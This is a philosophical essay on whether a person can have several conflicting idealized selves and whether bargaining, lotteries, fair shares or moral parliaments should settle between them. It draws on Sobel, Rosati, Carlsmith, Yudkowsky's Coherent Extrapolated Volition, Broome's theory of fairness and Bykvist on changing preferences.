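# Bargaining, lotteries and moral parliaments among a person's possible idealized selves

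## How one person can have several idealized selves

An idealized self is a version of a person after some correction, such as gaining full information, making her preferences coherent or reflecting for a long time. Many philosophers have used such selves to explain what is good for a person. On their view, a life is good for someone if an idealized version of her would want it for her, whatever she wants now. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want after such a correction. Both uses work smoothly only if the correction leads to one answer. If a person has several equally good idealizations that want different lives for her, something else has to settle what she should do. Some philosophers have turned to methods that groups use to settle disagreements, such as bargaining, drawing lots or voting in an assembly. Others think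 that the actual self, the person as she is now, should simply choose.

### Ideal advisors

Philosophers usually motivate idealization with a case from Bernard Williams. A man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Drinking it would do him no good, and what he would want if he knew the facts seems a better guide to what is good for him. Henry Sidgwick had set out this idea a century earlier. In the passage that Sobel (1997) quotes, a man's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately imagined them. John Rawls (1971) described the plan a person would settle on after careful reflection in light of all the relevant facts, and John Harsanyi (1982) added a state of mind favourable to rational choice. Peter Railton (1986) made an important change by asking what the fully informed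 person would want his actual self to want, which may differ from what the informed person wants for himself.

The pseudonymous crazy88, co-author of an online survey of these theories, gives the example of someone who means to see a film and so has good reason to look up the showing times. Her fully informed counterpart already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up, but would still advise her to do it. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, called the informed counterpart an "Ideal Advisor", and the name is now used for the whole family of theories. An advisor can be defined by its qualities (it knows everything, it makes no errors of reasoning) or by a process that starts from the actual person and changes her step by step. Only selves defined by such a process are "extrapolated" in crazy88's usage, but for most purposes "idealized self" can cover both kinds.

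Idealization removes a want in the petrol case, but Horne (2022) points out in *Too many cooks* that it also adds wants. A man who has never heard of kiwi-fruit doesn't want one. If he would love it once he tried it, most ideal advisor theorists will say that he has some reason to try it. The same holds for every career, friendship and pastime that he would come to love once he experienced it. So his corrected wants may well support more lives than he had in mind at the start.

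### Sobel and Rosati

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his objections is called "too many voices". The way a person values things changes over the years, so the fully informed version of her at twenty-five may give different advice from the one at fifty. A theorist could treat one moment as authoritative, but crazy88 thinks any such choice looks ad hoc. Combining advice from different moments requires an exchange rate between the selves' preferences, and there is no obvious one. The theorist could also claim that all the advisors agree in the end, but that would need its own argument.

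The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it gives a person only one idealized self for each moment. Someone deciding today could answer, with some justification, that today's idealized self is the one that counts. A disagreement that this answer can't resolve requires several idealized selves at a single time.

To compare her possible lives properly, a person would have to know what each would be like to live. That seems to require what Rosati calls a "birds-eye point of view", a standpoint that the person could occupy herself and that would take in all the points of view she would have in those lives. Rosati doubts that one perspective can hold so much. How a life feels depends on the person living it. A woman who became a contemplative nun might find a silent afternoon full, but if she had gone into politics instead, she might find the same afternoon unbearable. It is hard to see how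 one mind could have both reactions at full strength and also stand back and weigh them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel making a similar point, that the limitations full information would remove are part of what shapes our capacity to value things as we do.

The best way around this that Sobel could find was serial amnesia, in which the advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He didn't think it would work. Suddenly remembering a life after living thousands of others may be very unlike living it, so she could misjudge it. The procedure might also drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might see her ordinary counterpart as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that her counterpart would be better off dead.

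Strictly, these difficulties suggest that a person has no idealized self rather than several. But if no single standpoint can take in every life, a theorist can fall back on several standpoints that each take in some. As crazy88 concedes, none of the resulting selves has the experience to compare her own life with all the others, and any of them may overvalue or undervalue what she knows best.

### Nothing to hold fixed

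In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more general reason for expecting several idealized selves. He begins with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a part of its design called the "utility function slot". A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how strongly the agent prefers it. Idealizing Clippy is easy. One keeps the content of the slot fixed, adds as much knowledge and intelligence as one likes, and checks that the improved robot still wants paperclips.

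Human beings have no such slot. Their beliefs, values, habits and feelings are tangled together, and idealization is meant to turn them into something that could fill one. Nobody can test a method of idealization by checking whether it left the person's values unchanged, because on this theory her true values are whatever the method produces. Nor can anyone test it against an independent truth about value, because people adopt the theory in order to do without one.

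Better information alone does little to settle what a person's idealized self would want. It is enough for Alfred, one of Carlsmith's characters, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that the "puppy" is a robot with no feelings. Francene, however, prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. To be coherent, she must give up one of these preferences, but coherence alone doesn't determine which. Harriet has a sadistic wish for her colleague to suffer, and she also wishes to be rid of that wish. Most people would have her idealized self drop the sadism and keep the wish to be rid of it, but both desires are Harriet's, and ranking one above the other takes a further judgment that no fact she could learn about the world would supply.

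The order in which a person encounters people and ideas also matters. He might meet a woman who loves the Stoics and has a job in another state, move there with her, read Seneca, make new friends, and come to care about things he would not have cared about had he met someone else. Carlsmith suspects that the path could still affect what a person values even if every path eventually supplied the same information. He also imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and errors of logic, that reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing before she reads it, but afterward she will think it opened her eyes. Her idealized self therefore depends on whether her idealization should include the novel, which is the sort of question idealization was meant to answer.

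A person's present attitudes may not settle which method of reflection should define her idealized self. She may be as torn about methods as about everything else, and which one she favours could depend on something as trivial as what she ate for breakfast. Letting her idealized attitudes select the method is circular, because those attitudes depend on the method used. Even brainwashing could pass this test, since somebody brainwashed into loving paperclips may well approve of the process afterwards.

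This argument doesn't prove that a person's idealized selves would disagree. Carlsmith grants that the various methods of idealization might converge, and that even if they didn't, there would be a good deal of agreement. He supposes, for example, that hardly any of his own idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. But the argument removes the usual reason to expect convergence, which is that the person already contains something definite for all the methods to find. That seems enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes a single endpoint, a settled set of values at which every process of idealization stops. Carlsmith goes a step further and concludes that the choice then falls to the person herself.

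### Greenie

Horne illustrates the problem with a character called Greenie, who wants health, happiness, interesting work and people to love, as most people do, and also has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires about equally well as a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or a green-tech investment banker in Brussels. Someone who believes in objective values could accept only these lives, but a theorist who works only from Greenie's desires has no obvious reason to exclude eco-terrorism, which might give her close comrades, absorbing problems and an overwhelming sense of purpose. Leading a death cult devoted to shrinking the human population might suit her as well.

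Horne then poses a dilemma. Perhaps one idealized Greenie can survey all these lives and find several of them equally attractive, so that her advice to the actual Greenie is a tie. Or perhaps no single mind can hold both the biologist's outlook and the terrorist's, which is roughly Rosati's doubt, and Greenie therefore has several idealized selves. Some of these selves would get along, but others would disgust one another and have no common measure for settling their disagreement. Either way, Greenie's actual desires underdetermine what she should do, because they fit more than one answer and nothing else about her selects among them.

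The violent versions of Greenie are the weak part of the case. Most people who love forests also recoil from killing, and a correction that respected all of Greenie's wants would preserve that aversion. Horne replies that idealization need not preserve everything. If the banker may sacrifice some of her health for great gains elsewhere, as seems permissible, then in principle a self may drop one value altogether when the others gain enough. That may be right, but losing some health is very different from losing one's horror of murder. The case doesn't need the terrorist, because the conservationist and the banker are enough, provided that each has come to see the other's life as second best.

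Horne considers whether the virtues scientists use to choose between theories, such as elegance and simplicity, could break the tie between idealized selves. If these virtues are part of what makes a self ideal, every idealized self already has them in full, so they can't separate one from another. If they aren't, they are standards from outside the person, and they don't belong in a theory that grounds Greenie's good in her own wants. A more appealing tie-breaker is conservatism, which favours the idealized self who keeps the most of what Greenie values now. But what she keeps can be measured by number, by strength or by how long she has held it, and different measures may favour different selves. Even a single measure may produce ties.

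Horne also rejects conservatism on principle. Greenie's present outlook needed correcting, so he sees no reason to give an idealized self more authority for being close to it, and he holds that all her idealized selves have an equal claim on her. This argument seems too quick. An ideal advisor theory already gives the actual Greenie a special role, since it idealizes her and not her neighbour, and it isn't absurd to think that this role might favour an advisor she would recognize. The trouble with counting is the better objection because it applies even for someone who thinks closeness matters.

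### Spread, indeterminacy and ignorance

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) raised the same difficulty for AI. It proposed that the designers of a very powerful AI should have it work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky called what a person would want under these conditions her extrapolated volition, and he used "spread" for cases where it "becomes unpredictable, intractable, or random". For instance, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He distinguished spread from muddle, or self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you had it and complain if you didn't.

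A person may be undecided about what kind of person to become, and Yudkowsky noted that this could affect millions of her later decisions. Taking her wish to be better into account may widen or narrow the spread of her possible choices. For example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer. When the spread is large, he wanted the AI to leave options open, and in the worst case to stop and call a programmer rather than guess. In a later comment on crazy88's survey, he said that Sobel's first objection had been on his list of things to solve from the beginning, and he named a parliament of possible selves as the best model so far.

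Spread, however, covers both ignorance and indeterminacy, which call for different treatment. The 30% chance of wanting a banana may depend on something truly random, on something already fixed that nobody knows, or on a calculation too long for anyone to finish. In the last two cases, there is a fact about what you will want, but nobody knows it. Indeterminacy means that there is no such fact. For example, Shakespeare had a definite number of hairs on his head on his fortieth birthday, even though nobody knows it, while Hamlet has no such number.

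If a person is merely ignorant, one of her idealized selves is the right one and she can't tell which. More evidence would help her. Until she has it, a 30% weight on one self is the probability that it is the right one, and she can treat the decision like any other gamble. But if Horne and Carlsmith are right, in many cases several selves meet every condition the theory sets for being ideal, so there is no fact about which one is right. A 30% weight then can't be the probability that a self is the right one, and whoever assigns it needs to explain what else it means.

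How serious a problem disagreement among the idealized selves is also depends on what the selves are for. Ideal advisor theorists want to define a person's good, so their definition is incomplete wherever the advisors disagree. crazy88 reads Yudkowsky's proposal more modestly, as a way for an AI to find out what is valuable for people with reasonable though imperfect accuracy. Such a method can tolerate some disagreement among the selves, as a doctor can tolerate test results that don't quite match. But this assumes that a person's good is something separate from what the selves want. If it consists only in what they want, their disagreement can't be treated as measurement error.

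### Maya

In a simple example, Maya has exactly two idealized selves, the Scholar and the Carer. Both have full information, neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and there is no fact about which of them is the right one. The Scholar most wants Maya to give her life to research, and the Carer most wants her to give it to looking after other people. Maya could also lead a mixed life, with some of each. The numbers below come from an example in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), which is about an agent torn between moral theories rather than between selves.

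| Maya's life | Scholar's utility | Carer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Care | 0 | 1 |

A utility is a number for how good an option is by one self's standards, defined by that self's preferences among gambles. The Scholar thinks research is the best of the three lives and care the worst, so research gets 1 and care gets 0. The mixed life gets 0.7 because she is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of research and a 30% chance of care. The Carer's numbers work the same way, with care at 1 and research at 0.

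Each scale runs from that self's worst life to her best, and using 0 and 1 as the ends is only a convention. Writing the Scholar's utilities as 10, 7 and 0 would not change what she prefers. The table therefore contains no comparison between the selves. The two 0.7s in the middle row do not mean that the selves would be equally pleased with the mixed life, and the two 1s do not mean that the Scholar cares about research as much as the Carer cares about care.

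Adding the two selves' utilities gives a ranking that depends on the scale chosen for each self. The rows add up to 1 for research, 1.4 for the mixed life and 1 for care, so the mixed life comes first. If the Scholar's utilities are put on a scale from 0 to 10, the totals become 10, 7.7 and 1, and research comes first, although neither self's preferences have changed. Economists know this problem from comparing utilities between different people. Rosati mentions Allan Gibbard's defence of an older view, which he traces to Sidgwick, that the problem arises just as much within one person.

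A Pareto improvement is a change that is better by at least one self's standards and worse by none, so we can judge it without weighing one self's gains against another's losses. Suppose Maya could also lead a badly organized mixed life, worth 0.6 to the Scholar and 0.7 to the Carer. Moving from that to the ordinary mixed life is a Pareto improvement, since the Scholar gains and the Carer loses nothing, and it is hard to think of a reason against it that either self would accept. But no move among Maya's three original lives is a Pareto improvement. Going from research to the mixed life takes the Carer from 0 to 0.7 and the Scholar from 1 down to 0.7. Going from the mixed life to care helps the Carer again but takes the Scholar from 0.7 to 0.

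## Whether unfairness is possible within one person

If Maya gives her life to research, she picks the option that the Carer likes least, although the Carer is as well informed as the Scholar and has reasoned just as well. Some people will feel that Maya is being unfair to the Carer, and that she ought to have looked for a compromise or at least tossed a coin. This complaint would be familiar if the Scholar and the Carer were two of Maya's friends, but it is less clear whether it makes sense when both are versions of Maya herself.

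### Broome's theory of claims

John Broome's 1990 paper *Fairness* sets out what may be the best-known theory of fairness. Broome calls a reason for giving someone a good a claim if it is a duty owed to that person. Students have a claim to good teaching, for example, because their teacher owes it to them. Other reasons are not duties to the person who benefits. A hospital might treat an injured surgeon first so that she can help the other patients, not because it owes her earlier treatment.

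Needing something isn't enough to give a person a claim to it. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller gives the example of needing an onion for dinner. He may have a claim on a neighbour he has helped, but hardly anyone else owes him an onion. Broome mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude as possible sources of claims, and otherwise relies on our ordinary sense of who owes what to whom.

According to Broome, we should satisfy people's claims, and do so in proportion to their strength. Fairness concerns only the proportion. In an example from Newey's *Fairness and close personal relationships* (2022), Anna's claim to some money is twice as strong as Arron's, so fairness requires that she get twice as much. If the good can't be divided, Broome thinks a lottery can partly make up for the unequal result by giving people fair chances.

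Fairness in this sense is purely comparative, so people with equal claims who all get nothing can't complain of unfairness. Piller imagines a doctor who can treat either one patient or two others, where all three have equally strong claims. Whichever side she helps, she will treat equal claims unequally, so the only perfectly fair option is to help nobody. She should obviously still help somebody, because the benefit of treatment outweighs the unfairness.

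Broome denies that fairness is a matter of adding up claims and satisfying the larger total, because he says that would fail to recognize "the people's separateness". He also assumes several people in passages that Tomlin (2012) discusses in *On Fairness and Claims*. There Broome says that fairness mediates between "the conflicting claims of different people", and that unfairness harms the particular person whose claim gets less than its due. This doesn't settle the question about Maya, since Broome was writing about dividing goods among people and had no reason to discuss idealized selves. But anyone who applies his theory to them has to say who has the claims and who is harmed if Maya ignores them.

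### Claimants, evidence and standards

If the Scholar and the Carer are claimants, we first need to know what they have claims to. Piller points out that the same question comes up in medicine. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim to a scarce treatment than an old one, but if they have a claim only to medical attention, their ages make no difference. Similarly, each of Maya's idealized selves might have a claim to a life that is good by her own standards. The mixed life, at 0.7 for each, then looks like a reasonable division, although we would still have to defend using these scales to compare how far each self gets what she wants. Or each self might have a claim only to an equal say in the decision. An equal chance in a lottery would satisfy that claim, even if the lottery favoured research. So someone who thinks the selves are claimants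 can support bargaining, a lottery or a parliament, depending on what she thinks they have claims to.

This view has an awkward consequence. Suppose Maya could also drift from one dull job to another, and both selves would give that life a 0. Research is better than drifting for the Scholar and no worse for the Carer. Yet drifting would be perfectly fair in Broome's sense, since neither self gets anything, while research would not be. Drifting would therefore be better in one way, even if other considerations outweighed it. This idea has some plausibility when applied to separate people. Piller describes children who would rather give up a Sunday outing than see a sibling win the draw for it, and on Broome's theory they have a point. It is much harder to believe that wasting Maya's life would be better in one way because it disappointed both of her idealized selves. This is some evidence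 that we don't think of those selves as claimants, but not strong evidence, since many people also see nothing good about equality between persons when it benefits none of them.

On a different view, an idealized self is evidence about what is good for Maya. If two surveyors value a house at £300,000 and £340,000, the buyer may average their figures, hire a third surveyor or find out which of the two is more careful. Fairness doesn't require her to give the lower figure any weight. In the same way, Maya should ask how likely each self is to be right and choose the life with the highest expected value. If the two scales measure the same amounts of good and each self is equally likely to be right, the mixed life has an expected value of 0.7, and research and care have 0.5 each. She should then choose the mixed life for its higher expected value, whether or not it gives each self a share. If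 Maya came to think the Scholar was right with probability 0.8, research would have an expected value of 0.8 and she should choose it, and the Carer would have no complaint. A parliament could still be a useful way to pool the evidence, but a lottery would only be useful for breaking ties.

The evidence view works only if there is a fact about which self is right, and in Maya's case there is none. Indeterminacy fits best with the view that each idealized self is an admissible standard of Maya's good, one of several equally acceptable ways of making it precise. Some philosophers treat vague words such as "tall" in the same way. No exact height makes a man tall, and within a certain range one cut-off is as acceptable as another. A man of two metres is tall by every acceptable cut-off, while a man of 1.80 metres may be tall by only some. It would be odd to say that each cut-off is owed a fair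 share of the men counted as tall.

If the Scholar and the Carer are standards, Maya still has good reason to make Pareto improvements, but there is no fact about whether research, care or the mixed life is best. Which of these she may choose depends on the rule for choosing under several standards. A strict rule permits only lives that are best by at least one standard, so it allows research and care but forbids the mixed life, which both selves rank second. A more lenient rule permits any life unless another is better by every standard, so it allows all three. Neither rule favours the mixed life. Anyone who thinks Maya has special reason to compromise must be relying on something else, most naturally the idea of a fair division between claimants.

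### Why equal rank does not give equal shares

Horne argues that all of a person's idealized selves have equal standing because each is the same person with full information and no errors of reasoning, so none is more truly her than another. This may seem to imply that the selves are claimants.

Even if Maya's idealized selves rank equally, it doesn't follow that she owes each of them a share. A publisher who prints only one of two equally faithful translations of a poem does no wrong to the other, because nobody can owe a translation anything. But an employer choosing between two equally good applicants may well wrong one of them by never reading that person's application. To get from equal rank to fair shares, we need the further premise that each idealized self has a claim of some strength. We can't infer this from their equality, because selves with no claims at all would also be equal.

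The premise is easy to miss because Horne says that each idealized self has an equal "claim" on the person. In context, he seems to mean that each self is equally qualified to tell her what she has reason to do. But three equally qualified doctors who recommend different treatments don't each have a right to a third of the patient's treatment. Horne doesn't conclude that the selves deserve shares either. He discusses letting them vote, but prefers to let the actual person choose between them.

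Broome's theory explains unfairness by claims, so we have to know who has claims before we can tell what is unfair. We therefore can't show that the Carer has a claim by saying that it would plainly be unfair for Maya to disregard her. Tomlin regards this order of explanation as a weakness of the theory. He discusses a divorced father who takes neither his younger daughter nor the neighbour's daughter on a trip to the zoo. Only his own daughter has grounds for complaint, but Broome's theory can't explain why until we show that she has a claim the neighbour's child lacks. Similarly, we would need some independent reason to think that the Carer is like the daughter and not like the neighbour's child.

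An obvious reason would be that the Carer benefits if Maya follows her advice, but she doesn't seem to, at least if she is an advisor of the kind Railton described, who wants things for the actual person. The Carer's utility of 1 for the care life reflects how highly she ranks that life for Maya, not how much happiness the Carer would get from it. Similarly, a financial advisor may have strong views about how a client should invest, but she loses nothing if the client ignores them, because the money belongs to the client.

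In Horne's argument, the Scholar and the Carer have standing because each of them is Maya. But then whatever Maya owes to either of them she owes to herself. Comparative fairness requires at least two claimants, and here there is only one. Maya could also release herself from these obligations, as people generally can when something is owed to them. If the Scholar and the Carer were instead two people distinct from Maya, they could compete for shares, but it would be hard to see why either should have any say over her life. The defender of fair shares needs selves that are close enough to Maya to have authority over her and separate enough from each other to have competing claims.

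This dilemma isn't decisive, because a claimant might be less than a whole person. Still, the usual case for fair shares depends heavily on different people leading different lives.

### Trading one possible future for another

Rawls complained that utilitarians take a way of choosing that is sensible for one person and apply it to a whole society. Someone may reasonably have a painful operation now to be healthier in ten years, because the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. If the pain and the benefit went to different people, that justification would not apply.

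Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve applied this contrast to possible futures in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others* (2009). They imagine a healthy young adult who will soon develop one of two conditions, each with a 50% chance. One is a slight impairment that would make it difficult for her to walk more than two kilometres. The other is a very severe impairment that would confine her to bed, except for part of the day when others could help her into a chair and move her about. She can have only one of two treatments and must take it before she knows which condition she will get. The first would cure the slight impairment only. The second would help only with the very severe impairment, reducing it to a severe one that would let her sit up by herself all day but still leave her needing help to get around.

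Suppose she is indifferent between the treatments when she considers her own interests. For example, full health might be worth 1 to her, the slight impairment 0.9, the severe one 0.4 and the very severe one 0.3. Either treatment then gives her a 50% chance of gaining 0.1, which is an expected gain of 0.05. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger who wants to help her could reasonably be indifferent too.

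They compare this with a choice between two people, one who will certainly develop the slight impairment and one who will certainly develop the very severe one. The stranger can treat only one of them, and each would again gain 0.1 from treatment. But here it seems that he should treat the person facing the very severe impairment. In the one-person case, he could justify curing the slight impairment by saying that the young adult was giving up one possible gain for another possible gain of her own. He can't say this to someone who will certainly be bedridden and who gets nothing when he cures somebody else.

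Otsuka and Voorhoeve used this contrast to argue against the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient would otherwise be. That view favours treating the very severe impairment in both cases. Someone who holds it might deny that the stranger should be indifferent in the one-person case, since one of the young adult's possible futures is so bad. But the bad future would be a reason to protect her from a terrible life. It wouldn't mean that curing the slight impairment was unfair to her possible bedridden self, as though that self were another patient.

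If trades between possible futures wrong nobody, Maya's choice presumably wrongs nobody either. She could lead a life of research or a life of care, and if she chooses one, she alone loses the other. This seems to be the strongest reason to doubt that she can treat the Carer unfairly.

The comparison is less helpful for deciding which life Maya should give up. The young adult has a single set of preferences, so she can weigh a gain in one future against a gain in the other. Maya has no such way to weigh the Scholar's utilities against the Carer's, and in this respect their disagreement is like one between two people. She might therefore find it useful to borrow a method that people use when they can't compare their gains, such as bargaining, even if she owes nothing to either self. But she would need some other reason to accept the result, for instance that the method gives weight to both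 standards without requiring a common scale.

### Politics within a person

Some philosophers think that principles for living with other people also apply within a single life. In *The Politics of the Self*, Lenman (2009) sums up contractualism as the idea that I shouldn't treat you in ways I couldn't justify to you. Similarly, he argues, I should make choices now that I could justify to myself at other times in my life. In an example he takes from Derek Parfit, a young Russian nobleman plans to give away an estate he will inherit, but fears that by then he will have become a conservative and want to keep it. Lenman suggests that the nobleman look for a life that both his younger and his older self could find worth living.

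Such lives may exist even when the disagreement is deep. Lenman imagines a Christian conservative and a secular liberal who disagree about whether a pioneering feminist led an admirable life, but agree that a dedicated doctor did. A doctor who moved from one outlook to the other in middle age could approve of her life as a doctor throughout. Similarly, both of Maya's idealized selves might accept the mixed life.

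Lenman doesn't guarantee every part of a person a share, however. In another example, Derek is a neo-Nazi as a teenager and later becomes decent and liberal. The young Derek would despise the older Derek's life, but the older Derek may rely on his present values to dismiss this contempt as unreasonable. If we extended this approach to idealized selves, the actual person would have a large say in which of them counted. Greenie could ignore her eco-terrorist self because she finds terrorism unreasonable, despite what Horne says about equal standing.

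In *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity, and Liberalism*, Sebo comes closer to giving each part a fair share. He uses "personalities" for the patterns that result when a person's beliefs and values change from one situation to another, without implying a disorder. For example, someone may think at work that she should take a promotion, but at home that she should take a demotion and spend more time with her family. Sebo argues that her personalities have a duty to agree on a way of life that is a fair compromise between them, which might mean keeping her current job. Similarly, if her daytime personality wants her home by midnight and her night-time personality wants to stay out until 2am, they might settle on 1am. The daytime personality may then force her to leave the bar at 1am, but not at midnight.

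Some conflicts between parts of a person allow no compromise, as when one part wants to marry and another wants to stay single, or one wants to live in New York and another in Texas. Sebo accepts that the person may have to favour one personality in the end, but he wants her to decide by a procedure that gives equal consideration to each one's interests. This looks very much like what a defender of fair shares for idealized selves needs.

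But Sebo's argument rests on classical utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if it produces the most pleasure overall. John Stuart Mill and others defended toleration in society partly because people learn from different ways of living. Sebo thinks a person can benefit from her own inner variety for similar reasons. She can try out several kinds of life, become good at more roles and fall back on one part of her life when another goes wrong. A fair settlement lets her keep these benefits while limiting the indecision and half-heartedness that inner conflict causes. The duty to compromise depends on these effects, so it doesn't have to be a duty to the personalities themselves, as a claim in Broome's sense would be. Sebo grants that what sort of psychology produces the most good is an open empirical question, and he defends toleration partly because people need to experiment to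 find out. He also thinks people who reject utilitarianism should accept a similar view, but his argument here doesn't depend on that.

Sebo and Lenman are also writing about parts that exist at some time in a person's life. The work personality will be back at her desk on Monday, and she may accept the promotion while the home personality is absent. Lenman points out that if his past selves had skipped their exams, saved no money and neglected their friends, he would now be poor, ignorant and lonely. Such parts have to live with what the others do, so it makes sense for them to seek terms they can all accept. The Scholar and the Carer don't affect each other like this, because they are alternatives. If Maya gives her life to research, she may slowly come to resemble the Scholar, but no Carer will exist to live with the result or spoil her work.

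The intrapersonal arguments still have some bearing on Maya. She may already be studious during the week and devoted to her grandmother at weekends, and feel torn whenever one crowds out the other. Sebo's argument would apply to these two sides of her and could give her a good reason to prefer the mixed life. But a person's idealized selves needn't match the sides she has now. Someone who has never been on a boat might have an idealized self devoted to sailing. If she stays on land all her life, no past, present or future part of her need be disappointed, so a claim on the sailor's behalf would have to belong to someone who never exists.

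## Whether selves who will never exist can have claims

What Maya could owe the Carer depends on what the Carer is. The Carer might be only a description of what Maya would want if she had full information and reasoned without error, in which case the Carer will never exist, whatever Maya does. The Carer might instead be someone Maya will become if she spends her life looking after people, or a simulation run on a machine so that Maya could ask for her advice.

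### A self that is only a description

Ideal advisor theorists usually take full information to include knowing what every life open to Maya would be like. No choice she makes will give her that knowledge, so a Carer who has it is a merely possible self, one who has never existed and never will.

One argument that this Carer has no claims in Broome's sense is that ignoring a claim wrongs a particular person, and it is hard to see how Maya could wrong someone without going against that person's interests or will. The Carer has neither, because she will never exist. She won't resent it if Maya chooses research, or have a worse life because of it. Even if she would have wanted something else, she isn't there to want it. A friend who has died is different because she existed and trusted us, and many people think we should keep a promise to her even though she will never know if we break it.

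People seem to reason in the same way about the children they don't have. Roberts and Wasserman observe in *Harming Future Persons* that few of us think we can wrong people by never bringing them into existence. Some philosophers go further and accept moral actualism, which *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines as the view that we have moral reasons regarding the rights and welfare only of people who have existed, exist or will exist.

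In *Voices from another world*, Caspar Hare (2007) argued that moral actualism is false, partly because it can make the moral status of an action depend on whether anyone performs it. Suppose a couple could have a child whose short life would contain nothing but pain, and their choice affects no one else. If they decide against it, the child never exists, so her pain doesn't count, and actualism implies that it would have been permissible to have her. If they do have her, she is actual, her pain counts, and they have acted wrongly. So having the child is wrong only if they have her. That can't be right, because the couple who decided against it had an excellent reason, which was what the child would have gone through.

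Johan Gustafsson raises another objection to counting only actual people. In *The Need for Merely Possible People* (2024), he describes a case in which utilitarians who do this would have to make choices that are worse for everyone they count.

It would therefore be a mistake to argue that the Carer has no claims simply because she never exists, since the child whose parents spared her never exists either. A safer premise is that someone can have a claim on a decision only if she exists in at least one of its possible outcomes. The child meets this condition because she would have existed, and suffered, if her parents had chosen differently. The fully informed Carer doesn't, because nothing Maya can do would bring her into existence, so there is no outcome in which a life of research harms her or a life of care benefits her. An online essay, *Mistakes with nonexistent people*, makes the same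 distinction. It argues that people who won't exist under any of our choices are irrelevant to what we should do, but that people who would exist under one of them raise a real question.

Passing the test isn't enough for a claim. In *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021), Richard Chappell takes the middle position that we have reason to bring good lives into existence but may be modestly partial towards people who are already actual. Someone could agree with him and still deny that a couple who decide against having a happy child have treated that child unfairly. The couple have passed up something worthwhile, but nobody has a grievance. So even if Hare is right that merely possible people's interests matter, showing that they have claims would take a further argument.

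### A self that Maya could become

If the Carer doesn't need full information, Maya might become her. After thirty years of looking after people, Maya may well see things much as the Carer does, and thirty years in a laboratory may leave her with the Scholar's outlook. Each of these selves exists in one of the outcomes. But then Maya's choice produces the preferences that she hoped would guide it.

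Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who must choose between a teaching position in Oxford and a life in Sweden as a professional folk fiddler. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses, so the fact that he would endorse one of them once he was living it is no reason to choose it over the other. Similarly, if Maya became a researcher and was glad of it, this would be weak evidence that she had chosen well, because she would have been just as glad to be a carer.

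A choice can also lead someone to prefer the option he rejected. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist had already discussed someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he doesn't.

Suppose that only selves who come to exist have claims. If Maya chooses research, the Scholar is content and there is no Carer to complain. If she chooses care, the reverse is true, so she can't treat anyone unfairly. But the man thinking about marriage will disappoint an actual self whatever he does, so the view doesn't help either of them decide.

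Bykvist makes a related objection to the idea that a person's actual preferences determine which life is better for her. If research is best for Maya only if she chooses it, she has to know what she will do before she can work out what she should do, and by then she has nothing left to deliberate about. We could avoid this by judging all her possible lives by the preferences she actually has. But then, if she became a researcher, the Scholar's preferences would determine how well off she would have been as a carer, even though she would have had a quite different character in that life. Bykvist thinks this gives up one of the main attractions of basing a person's good on her preferences, which is that the standard changes as she does.

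Bykvist thinks full information would bring the possible selves into agreement only in some cases. Many people want to be married only if they would still want it once they were married, and such a person will lose interest if he learns that he would regret it. But people don't hold their ideals on this condition. If I want to be honest, I want to be honest even in a future where I have stopped caring about honesty. So if looking after others is an ideal for the Carer, she may not change her mind when she learns that Maya the researcher wouldn't miss it.

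### Counting preferences that depend on the choice

The table below gives made-up numbers for how Maya feels about two lives now, and how she would feel about both if she led either one. Positive numbers mean she favours the life, and negative numbers mean she dislikes it. Unlike the earlier utilities for the Scholar and the Carer, these numbers have a real zero, and for now we can suppose they also have a common unit.

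| Maya's attitudes | To research | To care |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 7 | 3 |
| If she does research | 6 | −2 |
| If she looks after others | 1 | 8 |

On Bykvist's view, we should judge each life only by the attitude Maya would have to it while leading it. Research gets 6 and care gets 8, so care is better for her. The −2 and the 1 don't matter, because each is an attitude to a life she wouldn't be leading.

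Bykvist defends this with a case in which two ways of judging lives conflict. If a person led the first of two lives, she would feel indifferent to it (0) and dislike the second (−2). If she led the second, she would favour it (6), but she would favour the first even more (8). The first life may seem better for her, because she would prefer it whichever one she led. But she would be indifferent to the first life while living it, and she would be pleased with the second. It seems natural to conclude that the second life is good for her and the first isn't, in which case the first can't be better. Bykvist concludes that preferences between lives shouldn't settle which is better, and I think most people who imagined living the two lives would agree.

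He also explains why we shouldn't average all the possible selves' attitudes to each life. Suppose someone would loathe both lives if she led the first (−20 each) and love both if she led the second (20 each). Each life then averages 0, but the second is better for her, since she would love leading it and would be miserable leading the first.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, also considers how a person would feel in the life she leads, but he counts her present attitudes too. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves. Her present self is the chief executive, who decides on behalf of them all. She values an outcome by taking a weighted average of the utilities that her selves in that outcome would assign to it at different times. If she isn't sure what an option will lead to, she uses her present beliefs about how likely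 each outcome is.

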